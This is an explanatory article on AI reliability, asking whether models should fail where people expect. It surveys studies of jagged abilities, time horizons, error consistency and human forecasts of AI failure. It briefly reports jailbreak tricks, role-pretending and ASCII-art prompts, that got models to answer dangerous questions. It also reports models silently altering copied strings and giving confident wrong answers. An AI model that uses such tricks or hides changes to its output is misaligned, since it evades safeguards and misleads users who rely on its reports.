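# Should AI Systems Fail Where People Expect? Human-Like Difficulty Profiles as a Goal for AI Reliability

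## What a human-like difficulty profile is and why it is disputed

An AI system has a *human-like difficulty profile* when it almost always solves the tasks that people find easy and makes its errors on tasks that people find hard. People usually follow this pattern, so we expect someone who fails calculus to be able to add up a restaurant bill. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may solve the calculus problem and get the bill wrong. Its users then have trouble deciding which answers to check, because how hard a question looks, which they would go by with a colleague, can mislead them. Some researchers want developers to train models until their errors fall where people expect them. Others think that systems that work so differently from people, especially those that outperform them, will keep failing in unexpected places, so users should rely on something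 other than their own sense of what is hard.

*Human difficulty* here means how hard a task is for people. Researchers measure it by the share of people who fail the task, or by the share whom people expect to fail it. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, used expectations, on a scale from 0 to 100 where unscrambling "efe" into a word scores about 18 and unscrambling the letters of "acknowledgements" about 97. The difficulty people expect can differ from what a task demands. Spitzer and Holstein (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, distinguish objective difficulty, which depends on countable features of the task, from perceived difficulty. They also note that researchers often gauge perceived difficulty by average performance for people and by the probabilities a model assigns to its answers for machines,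 so difficulty for people and difficulty for a model may be measured in quite different ways.

A system's *difficulty profile* is its success rate *s(d)* on tasks of each level of human difficulty *d*. In a human-like profile, *s(d)* is close to 100% on easy tasks and falls on hard ones. *Difficulty concordance* is the degree to which a system's errors are concentrated on tasks that people find hard. A system can have considerable concordance without a human-like profile. If its success rate falls from 95% on the easiest tasks to 40% on the hardest, for example, its errors are concentrated on the hard tasks, but one in twenty of its answers to the easiest tasks is still wrong, so the user cannot safely leave any of them unchecked. That user lacks a *safe operating region*, a range of tasks in which the system almost never errs or people reliably catch its errors. *Jaggedness* is the general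 term for uneven ability, with success on some hard tasks and failure on others that look easier.

### Accuracy, predictability and likeness to human error

Much of the argument goes wrong because three properties are easily confused: how often a system is right, how well people can predict its errors, and how closely those errors resemble human ones. In a hypothetical example that separates them, systems A, B and C each answer 100 questions and get 90 right, and the user has time to check 20 answers.

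- System A makes all ten of its errors on the 20 questions that people find hardest. The user checks those and catches every error.
- System B makes its ten errors evenly across all levels of difficulty. The same 20 checks catch about two, and about eight wrong answers go through.
- System C makes its ten errors on the only ten questions that involve counting the letters in a word, which people find easy. Checking the hard questions catches none of them, but a user who has learned about the quirk catches all ten with ten checks.

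All three systems are equally accurate. A and C are both predictable, but only A makes human-like errors. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economics paper, bases its theory on the gap between accuracy and predictability. In its theory, how much people gain from a system depends on both its average quality and whether they can find the regions where it is reliable. System C complicates the argument for human-like errors because it shows that a system can be predictable without them. However, people have to learn C's pattern of errors first, and may have to learn it again when the next version comes out.

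Whether errors are human-like depends on what they look like as well as where they occur. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising simple chess endgames. The models could write a working board with draggable pieces but often filled it with illegal positions. A novice programmer might have struggled to make the pieces draggable but would have checked that the page was usable for practice.

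*Error correlation* is the degree to which two people or systems err on the same tasks. It matters because a reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the system will tend to miss them. Low error correlation is one source of *complementarity*, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. Two models can have correlated errors while both differ from people. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an example from word puzzles with spelling constraints. Models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people found them easy and the words were plainly in the models' vocabulary. The models agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard (an average rank correlation of 0.457) more than any one of them agreed with human solvers, but the two comparisons used different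 units, so the gap is only suggestive.

People tend to overlook all this and assume that what is hard for them is also hard for the machine, an assumption called *human projection*.

### Why the usual safeguards assume human mistakes

Human projection is sensible when the other party is human, and many institutions depend on it. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), an essay in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, gives several examples. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make more mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery and count the instruments. Bookkeepers enter every sum twice, and appeal courts review the decisions of lower courts.

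These routines work because human mistakes follow familiar patterns. One calculus error makes others likely, so a teacher who marks five answers learns something about the sixth. Mistakes come at the edge of a person's knowledge, which helps a supervisor know where to look. People also often admit ignorance in the areas where they make mistakes. A student who gets calculus questions wrong will also answer some of them with "I don't know". Mistakes increase with tiredness and distraction too, which is why rotating the dealers helps.

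Schneier and Sanders argue that language models break this pattern. The models' errors seem to come at random times and do not cluster by topic, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. Models also express no less confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. If Schneier and Sanders are correct, people can learn little about the rest of a model's calculus by checking a sample of it, and a confident tone is no evidence that an answer is right.

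The essay offers examples but no measurements, and its claim about randomness is too strong. Zhou and colleagues had already found that models fail more often as tasks get harder for people, although they still fail on some easy tasks. The claim about confidence has held up better. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, each model rated the difficulty of every problem from 1 to 10 in a separate session, without solving it. The ratings identified the very hardest problems, but below that level they barely predicted whether the model would succeed. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on problems the model had rated easy.

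Schneier and Sanders also concede that some of the models' strange behavior is more human than it looks. A small change in wording can flip a model's answer, but pollsters know that wording changes people's answers too. Some tricks that get models to ignore their makers' rules, such as pretending to be somebody else, would also work on people. Others would not: one group got a model to answer dangerous questions by writing them in ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters.

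They draw two possible directions for research from this. One is to engineer models that make more human-like mistakes. Developers already use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses that human raters approve. Schneier and Sanders suggest that similar training could penalise a model more heavily for mistakes that people find less intelligible. Existing safeguards against human mistakes would then work on the model's mistakes too.

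The other direction is to leave the mistakes as they are and build new systems for catching them. Because a machine does not get bored or annoyed, one can ask it the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers, which few human experts would tolerate. Making a model double-check its own work helps somewhat, although it can also produce a plausible but false explanation of its error. Whichever direction research takes, they would limit AI systems to decisions that suit the systems' actual abilities.

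### Hard for people, easy for machines

Human and machine difficulty differed long before chatbots. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to give a computer an adult's performance on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that natural selection has had an enormous span of time to refine sight and movement, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The older skills run so smoothly that people do not notice how much work they take.

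Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, contrasts two tasks. People find it very hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, but computers could multiply them in the 1950s. Drawing a box around each cat in a photograph is easy for a person, yet computers did not match people at it until the 2010s. He thinks Moravec's explanation needs amending, because a skill's evolutionary age alone does not make it hard to reproduce. Basic communication is old too, and computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds that the skill must also have been under strong selection, with individuals who were better at it leaving more descendants.

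Erdil thinks the paradox surprises people because they call a task hard when ability at it varies a great deal. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, whereas nearly everyone sees and walks about equally well, so mathematics looks hard and walking looks easy. If he is right, human judgments of difficulty partly reflect how much people differ in ability, and there is no particular reason to expect the same tasks to be hard for machines. He still expects some correlation between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines, because he thinks brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles. In his view, the peculiar priorities of natural selection obscure that correlation.

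The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox is real. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has ever tested it and that it appears true because of which tasks researchers choose to discuss. Tasks can be easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, which makes four groups. Tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, interest no one. Few serious researchers work on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, because progress is so slight. Anyone who looks only at the other two groups, where people and machines differ, will see a strong inverse relation between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines.

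His point about selection is a good one, and it also applies to jaggedness, since a collection of startling failures cannot show how common such failures are. But the mismatches are still real. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, robots still succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Within a single kind of task, human and machine difficulty can be fairly closely related or unrelated. On the Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on the items that more of the human judges got right, yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments had missed. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) examined automated marking of short school answers and found no reliable link between how consistently human markers scored a question and how well models scored it. It warned practitioners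 against "anthropomorphizing item difficulty", although disagreement among markers is only one rough sign that a question is hard.

The current vocabulary dates from 2023, when the working paper version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) described an experiment with management consultants. It used the term "jagged technological frontier" for the boundary of what AI can do, which can separate tasks that seem similarly difficult. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted about "jagged intelligence", giving the example of a model that solved complex mathematics but got wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026) reports in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, replied within minutes to point out the earlier phrase, and that Karpathy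 acknowledged he might have come across it.

### The two questions

People disagree about two separate questions, and can answer yes to one and no to the other. The first is whether developers can give AI systems a human-like difficulty profile that would last as the systems came to outperform people. The second is whether this would be worthwhile, given how much ability the systems might lose and what other ways there are of catching errors.

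Among those who favour the goal, Zhou and colleagues propose adding difficulty concordance to the training objective, and Mineault and colleagues propose training on the mental processes behind human behaviour, so that failures become easier to anticipate. Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, expects jaggedness to remain a large part of AI. He also reports the opposite prediction, from the writer Tomas Pueyo, that ability will grow so fast that even a system's weakest areas will surpass any human and jaggedness will stop mattering.

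Other doubts concern capable systems in particular. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that as models grew larger, their errors on easy questions became more coherent (less variable and more systematic), while their errors on the hardest questions tended to become less coherent, though this second trend was noisy. Some people would not want human-like errors even if they could have them, because a system that fails where people succeed, and succeeds where they fail, leaves more room for the two to complement each other.

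The main alternatives do not rely on what people find difficult. One is *abstention*, in which a system declines to answer or passes the task to someone else. This lowers *coverage*, the share of tasks that the system answers. Another is a confidence signal, which helps only if it has good *calibration*, meaning the system is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The last is *verification*, which means checking the answer itself by test, proof or evidence instead of predicting whether it is likely to be right. A programmer who tests a piece of code does not need to know whether a person would have found it hard to write.

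## Measurements of where language models fail

### Difficulty as people expect it

The 2024 *Nature* paper by Zhou and colleagues, the source of the 0-to-100 scale described above, is the usual starting point for this question. They tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, an open model built by an international group of researchers. The questions covered five areas: addition, anagrams, geography, science, and rearranging information, such as putting data into a new format. They asked each question in 15 wordings, because a model may succeed with one and fail with another. They collected about 4.2 million answers and sorted them into correct, incorrect and avoidant, meaning that the model declined or talked around the question.

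The avoidant category matters because a refusal, unlike a wrong answer, warns the user. The larger models trained to follow instructions avoided fewer questions than early models, but many of the extra answers were wrong. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads a research group on AI and society, commented on the paper for Science Media Centre Spain and singled out this tendency to give plausible but incorrect answers instead of avoiding the question.

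Zhou and colleagues needed a single difficulty scale to compare additions with anagrams. For each task, they used features that make it harder, such as the number of digits to carry in a sum or the number of letters in a scrambled word. In the first of two human studies, they asked people how hard they expected such questions to be, and used the replies to convert the features into scores on the scale. An addition and an anagram that both score 30 should therefore seem about equally hard to people. Users rely on such expectations when deciding whether to check an answer, but people may be wrong about how often others fail.

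Zhou and colleagues also needed a stricter measure than correlation. In a hypothetical example, two systems each answer 100 questions at each of five difficulty levels, and each gets 300 of the 500 right.

| Level of human difficulty | Sloping system | Stepped system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | 45% | 0% |
| 5 (hardest) | 30% | 0% |

The sloping system has a perfect rank correlation between difficulty and failure, because its success rate drops at every level. The stepped system's rank correlation is only 0.87, because several of its levels have the same success rate. But the stepped system is the one people can rely on, because its user can leave the first 300 questions unchecked, whereas the sloping system gets one in ten of even the easiest questions wrong. A measure of concordance should rank the stepped system higher. One simple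 version is the probability that a randomly chosen solved question is easier than a randomly chosen failed one, counting ties as half. The stepped system scores 100% and the sloping system 75%, where 50% would be chance. The measure Zhou and colleagues used also gives a perfect score only to a step-shaped profile.

The study found that human difficulty predicted correctness well, but no model had a range of easy questions on which it made no errors, and the gains from larger models and further training came mostly on hard questions. Such gains can greatly improve a system while making difficulty a much worse guide to where its mistakes are. Suppose a system answers 8,000 easy questions with 99% accuracy and 2,000 hard ones with 70% accuracy. It makes 680 errors, 600 of them on hard questions. If a better version reaches 97% on the hard questions and stays at 99% on the easy ones, it makes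 only 140 errors, but 80 of them are on easy questions.

A safe operating region could still exist if people caught the errors, but in the second human study, participants who judged whether a model's answers were right often accepted wrong ones. In AlphaGalileo's press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Wout Schellaert, one of the paper's lead authors, said that user supervision was no solution because people rely too much on models and fail to recognise incorrect results at various levels of difficulty. His conclusion goes a little far, since people with a calculator or search engine might do better, but the study does count against relying on unaided readers to catch errors.

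### Newer models on questions people find easy

The models in that study date from 2023 or earlier, and the general trend has held since. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on text-processing tasks, using 19 combinations of task and language. The average rank correlation between human and model performance was 0.52. The correlation was 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.57 for the smaller, older GPT-4.1 Mini, but a difference of that size means little with only 19 data points. These figures give no evidence that better models are closer to people in which tasks they find difficult.

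The easy tasks that models fail have changed. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 models on the tedious tasks that economists use in experiments to make participants exert effort. The models averaged 100% on addition and 94.1% on decoding letters. They did badly at undemanding visual tasks, such as counting the zeros in a display, and at copying strings of special characters, which they tended to tidy up without saying so. Zhou and colleagues had found no error-free region in any of five areas, including addition, so some easy regions have since become safe or nearly so. Ranking these tasks by how much thought they demand would still not have correctly predicted which ones models fail.

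Results on the Dutch puzzles in *The Shared Word* are similar. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized open model, solved 17.8% of the items that all three human judgments got wrong and 46.8% of those that all three got right. It did better where people did better, but it still failed more than half of the items on which people did best. The weakest models hardly showed this pattern. When the researchers inspected the items that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved and people had not, they could not find a single cause.

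Results on exam questions are the most favourable. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four sets of questions, from a medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test, and the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, the American college entrance test. The difficulty scale came from real students' results, not from anyone's expectations. In the easiest third of each set, the share of questions that most of the models failed was zero in two sets, 0.4% in the third and 1.3% in the fourth. This is good evidence that shared failures on easy exam questions are rare, but weaker evidence about any particular model, because a question that only one model gets wrong does not count.

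Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, have reduced these problems but not eliminated them. The first ones had the same problems as earlier models, at least in the dozens of anecdotal examples from o1-preview, o1-mini and other 2024 models that Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected in a companion document. More systematic tests followed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3 model with and without reasoning. Reasoning made the models more accurate and consistent, but they still often changed their answers when the researchers reworded a question. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), reasoning raised Claude's score on hard questions about grammatically complex sentences from 18.0% to 58.8%. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*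 (2025) used subtly altered versions of prompts from a standard test, and even GPT-5, the most consistent model, scored 18.3% lower than on the originals. Overall, reasoning seems to improve accuracy at every level of difficulty, especially where there was most room to improve.

### Working time as a measure of difficulty

Expected failure is hard to collect for long tasks, so several groups have used the time a person needs instead. The best-known example is *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and Kwa and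 colleagues used the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length.

They then fitted a curve for each model. The probability of success is σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where *t* is the human time for the task and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%, so *h* is the model's *50% time horizon*. The parameter β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. With a very large β, the model would solve almost every task shorter than *h* and fail almost every longer one.

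Averaged over all the models, success fell steadily with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for about 80% of the variation. This strong correlation supports the view that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. But success did not drop sharply at any one task length. The length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues did not have enough tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence. They also note that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models.

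Human time is an imperfect scale of difficulty because it leaves out failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. It also depends on who does the work. On a set of METR's own code changes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' success matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's newer data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, allowing the relation between human completion time and difficulty for AI to be curved. Over the whole range it was close to a straight line, but between 2 and 30 minutes it was nearly flat, so a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for the AI systems than one that takes two minutes. Many of the jobs that people give a chatbot probably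 fall within that range, where the time a person would need is little help in predicting whether the chatbot will succeed.

The relation may be even weaker outside software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models on more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Workers with experience of each task gave over 60,000 ratings of the models' answers. An answer counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. Success declined only slightly with the time a person would need. Starting from a 60% chance of success, a task ten times as long had a chance about 6.6 percentage points lower. The slope in METR's data was four times as steep. Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish their slope from zero in about half of the job families,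 including legal work.

Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for why their curve was flatter than METR's. Excluding METR's shortest tasks barely changed the slope of its curve. Errors in workers' time estimates could flatten a curve, but a typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. They think the most likely cause is the kind of task, since METR's software tasks mostly have one checkable outcome and office work often does not. The ratings may also contribute, because if workers accept some poor answers and reject some good ones more or less at random, every success rate moves towards the middle. The prompts also contained all the necessary information and asked for answers under 700 words, which removes much of what makes long tasks hard for an AI system.

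If the flat curve is even roughly right, how long a task would take a person is a poor guide to whether a model's work needs checking. Success rates were between 44% and 67% for most of the tasks, which ranged from about six minutes of human work to about five days, so nothing in that range is safe to leave unchecked. Frontier models did improve quickly, from about 60% to over 70% on 90-minute tasks between the spring of 2024 and the autumn of 2025. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, whereas larger models beat smaller ones from the same period mainly on short tasks. Zhou and colleagues had found that scale helped mostly on hard questions. These two findings about scale conflict only if long tasks are also the hard ones, and the flat slopes suggest that in office work they often are not.

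### How quickly success falls off

The gap between the 80% and the 50% horizon also shows how a system goes wrong during a long task. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simple explanation of METR's results, in which an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every equal stretch of a task. If a task has *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*, so the success rate halves each time the task grows by a certain fixed length. The 80% horizon should then be log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon.

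Mineault and colleagues calculated the ratio for newer models from METR's figures. It was close to 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, as Ord's account predicts. It has stayed at about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 onwards, while the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Mineault and colleagues put the ratio at 0.04 for people, and consider a low ratio a good sign because it means the risk of failure declines as the work goes on. People notice that something is wrong and change course, and models do this much less often.

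The human figure is shaky because it comes from a curve drawn through two points in METR's early data, a 50% success rate on tasks of about 90 minutes and a 20% rate on tasks of 16 hours. If it is roughly right, people are further than models from a step-shaped profile, which would have a ratio of 1. With these ratios, if a person and a model both had even odds on a 16-hour task, the model's success rate would drop below 80% at about three hours and the person's at about 40 minutes. People do far better than the models on long tasks, but task length is a worse guide to whether they will fail. A model trained to copy the human curve would therefore do better on long tasks, but its failures would be harder to predict from task length.

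### Systematic and random errors

Whether an error recurs matters as much as where it falls. Asking a model the same question again will often reveal a random mistake, because the answers disagree, but a systematic mistake comes back each time. *The Hot Mess of AI*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, separates these two kinds of error by running each model on the same question at least 30 times. Bias is the part of the error that comes from the model's typical answer being wrong, and variance is the part that comes from its answers varying. *Incoherence* is variance as a share of the total error, so it is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and 1 for a model whose mistakes are entirely scattered.

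In tests with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen 3 family, incoherence grew with the length of the models' reasoning. This was partly because harder questions take more reasoning. But even among answers to the same question, the longer half was much more incoherent than the shorter half, although about as accurate. Combining many answers reduced the incoherence. Larger Qwen models made fewer errors overall. As noted earlier, their errors were also more systematic on easy questions and, less clearly, more scattered on the hardest.

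Repeating a question, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, should often expose an error when the question is hard. On easy questions it will work less well as models grow, because the few remaining errors are the ones the model makes every time. However, "easy" in this experiment means that the largest Qwen model reasoned only briefly about the question. People did not rate how hard the questions were, so it is unknown whether errors change in the same way with difficulty for people.

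Nguyen and Fithian found related evidence in METR's data, where each AI system attempts each task several times. If human time captured everything about a task's difficulty and the attempts were independent, about 60% of these sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. In fact, 83% were. So a given system tends to succeed or fail consistently on a given software task, and much of what determines the outcome has nothing to do with how long a person would take. Users could learn failures this consistent, as with the system in the earlier example that could not count letters, but they would have to learn them from the system's record.

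### Whether models know what people find hard

A model that could tell which questions people find hard might at least warn them when its errors were likely to surprise them. Li and colleagues tested whether models can judge this difficulty, using their four sets of exam questions. They showed each model a question with its correct answer and asked how hard it would be for students. The average rank correlation between the models' estimates and the students' actual results was 0.28. It was 0.41 on SAT mathematics and 0.13 on the medical exam. Newer models were not reliably better, with GPT-5 at 0.34 and GPT-4.1 at 0.44. The models mostly underestimated the difficulty, and their estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results.

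Telling a model to imagine itself as a weak, average or strong student gave erratic results, although averaging over the roles raised GPT-5's correlation to 0.47. When models answered the questions as a weak student, their scores usually changed by less than one percentage point, so they failed to simulate the student's lack of knowledge.

Li and colleagues also measured how difficult questions were for the models by which ones the models got wrong. This measure matched the students' difficulty about as weakly as the models' ratings did, with correlations from 0.13 on the medical exam to 0.39 on SAT mathematics. They call this mismatch the curse of knowledge. On the medical exam, more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students. The low correlations are partly a statistical effect. If nearly every model gets nearly every question right, there are few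 errors to compare with the students' difficulty, and the measured correlation will be low whatever the models are like. Any measure of concordance will have the same problem as models improve, unless researchers keep finding questions that the models fail.

Li and colleagues also checked whether each model gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions it had got wrong. On average, models did so only 56% of the time, where chance is 50%, and GPT-5 did best at 67%. Li and colleagues conclude that models cannot predict their own limitations. That conclusion needs caution, because the ratings were estimates of how students would do, made with the correct answer in view. A teacher's sense of what pupils find hard would not reveal much about the teacher's own mistakes either. *Wrong and More Confident* provides better evidence for the conclusion, since it found only a weak link between models'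 own difficulty ratings and their success. Li and colleagues do show that a model's ratings of what people find hard are a poor guide both to what people find hard and to which questions the model gets wrong.

### Putting a number on jaggedness

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a way to summarise how uneven a model's abilities are. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of human scores. A result of +2 means that the model is two standard deviations better than the average person, or the average expert if experts are the comparison. They cap the results at a limit, such as 3 in either direction, so that one superhuman skill does not dominate the rest. These scores make up the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard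 deviation is its jaggedness index.

Morris and colleagues' worked example has only two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on a mathematics competition, 1.99 standard deviations above the human average of 6.24 (the standard deviation was 3.5). On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41%, 1.02 standard deviations below the human average of 64.2%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above the human average on both tasks, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations. The index fell from 1.50 to 0.91, so the newer model is both better and more even across the two tasks. Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method and make no claim about the models in general.

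A perfectly smooth model, one that is better or worse than people by the same margin on every task, would have an index of 0. But a low index does not imply a human-like difficulty profile, because the index compares whole tasks and ignores which questions within a task the model fails. A model could do far better than people at arithmetic on average and still get some of the easiest sums wrong. The cap also means that any model more than three standard deviations above people on every task has an index of 0, however uneven its performance is beyond that point.

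The result also depends on which tasks go into the profile. Morris and colleagues discuss three sources: human cognitive abilities, practical skills, and the tasks people use AI for. They point out that a list of human abilities may miss skills that only machines have. A profile based on current uses of AI would be the most useful to someone deciding where to use a model, but it would change whenever those uses changed.

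### From averages to single answers

All of these measurements describe groups of questions, but people usually have to judge one answer at a time. Overall benchmark scores have had limited power to predict success on individual questions, and Zhou and others tried to improve on this by replacing the single scale of difficulty with 18 scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates each question by how much of each kind of ability or knowledge it demands, and uses the ratings to predict whether a given model will get an unseen question right. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which uses the same material, the first version covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, each rated on open-ended scales that start at 0. The predictions are still probabilities, and they are no longer based on what people find hard overall.

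Benchmarks can show that a model's success declines as questions get harder for humans, and a few errors are enough to show that a supposedly safe region is unsafe. Proving that a region is safe is much harder. If a model answers 300 easy questions without a mistake, we can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate on such questions is below about 1%. A service that handles 10,000 of them a day could still give nearly 100 wrong answers daily. This estimate also assumes that users' questions resemble those in the benchmark, in wording as well as subject, which the experiments with reworded prompts give some reason to doubt. Even if the exact error rate were known, a user could not tell from it whether a particular answer was wrong.

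## Experiments on how people predict AI failures

People usually guess how well a chatbot will do on their next task from the answers they have already seen, since they seldom have a benchmark to consult. Several research groups have run experiments on how people make these guesses and how far the guesses mislead them.

### What an easy mistake tells people

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe a way of judging performance that they call the ability model. Each person or system has a single level of ability and each task a single level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and solving a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than solving an easy one. A teacher who judges this way worries more when a pupil fails an easy question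 than when the same pupil fails a hard one. Designers of standardised tests use models of this kind to estimate what students can do.

A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong pupils correctly answer 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, while weak pupils correctly answer 80% and 20%. If the pupil fails a hard question, the chance that they are strong drops from 50% to 33%, because weak pupils fail hard questions twice as often as strong ones. If the pupil fails an easy question, the chance drops to 9%, because weak pupils fail those ten times as often. A correct answer raises the chance to only 55% on an easy question, but to 75% on a hard one.

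This reasoning works well for pupils but can go wrong for an AI system if people use the wrong measure of difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people estimate how hard a task is for an AI system as a weighted average, λ × (human difficulty) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI system). If λ is 0, people ignore human difficulty, and if λ is 1, they assume that each task is as hard for the system as it is for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula from the idea that people have only a vague impression of what is hard for a system, so they start from what they know about humans and adjust. The vaguer the impression, the larger λ is. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore do not call human projection a bias, since it may be a sensible response to knowing very little.

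### Forecasting ChatGPT's mathematics

To test whether people reason this way, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured each problem's difficulty for humans by the share of adults, recruited online, who got it wrong. They also gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, including the easiest.

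In one experiment, 911 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and 222 others did the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants first tried each problem themselves, and they earned a small bonus for accurate forecasts. The forecasts for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, although its real success rate hardly changed. People overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

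Forecasts for a human fell from 85% to 30%, about twice as steeply as forecasts for ChatGPT. One explanation is that people only partly project human difficulty onto ChatGPT. Another, which Dreyfuss and Raux found evidence for, is that people think ChatGPT is better at mathematics than most humans. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, forecasts for a human fell at almost the same rate as the forecasts for ChatGPT.

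Dreyfuss and Raux then showed each participant how ChatGPT had done on one other problem and let them revise a forecast. As the ability model predicts, a success raised forecasts more if the problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. Difficulty mattered more for successes: Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that solving one of the hardest problems raised a forecast by about 13 percentage points more than solving one of the easiest, while failing an easy problem lowered it by only about 5 points more than failing a hard one. This may be partly because participants were always forecasting performance on hard problems, which other hard problems resembled more closely. But if the asymmetry is general, seeing an AI solve a hard problem raises people's expectations more than seeing it fail an easy one lowers them.

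How badly projection misleads people depends on the system. The flat profile in this experiment came from a 2023 model on one kind of problem, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that human difficulty did predict where models failed. *SciPredict* (2026), which tested whether models can predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences, also found that models were less accurate on questions that people rated as harder. People's ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings of difficulty and confidence did. Someone who relies on human difficulty to predict failures will often do better than chance.

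People may project onto AI systems about as much as they project onto each other. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices that an AI system or other people would make. They projected their own choices onto both to roughly the same degree, but their predictions were, on average, much less accurate for the AI systems. The experiment tested predictions about preferences, not difficulty.

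### Deciding what to delegate

Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically how projection can lead a firm to give an AI system all of its tasks or none. Suppose AI is better than people at the tasks people find hard and worse at the ones they find easy. The best policy is then to use it only for the hard ones. A firm that tries this will see the AI system outperform its staff, conclude that the system has higher ability and must therefore be better at the easy tasks too, and hand those over as well. A firm that starts out pessimistic and never uses AI gets no evidence that could change its mind. If the technology gradually improves, such firms adopt it too late and then use it for too much.

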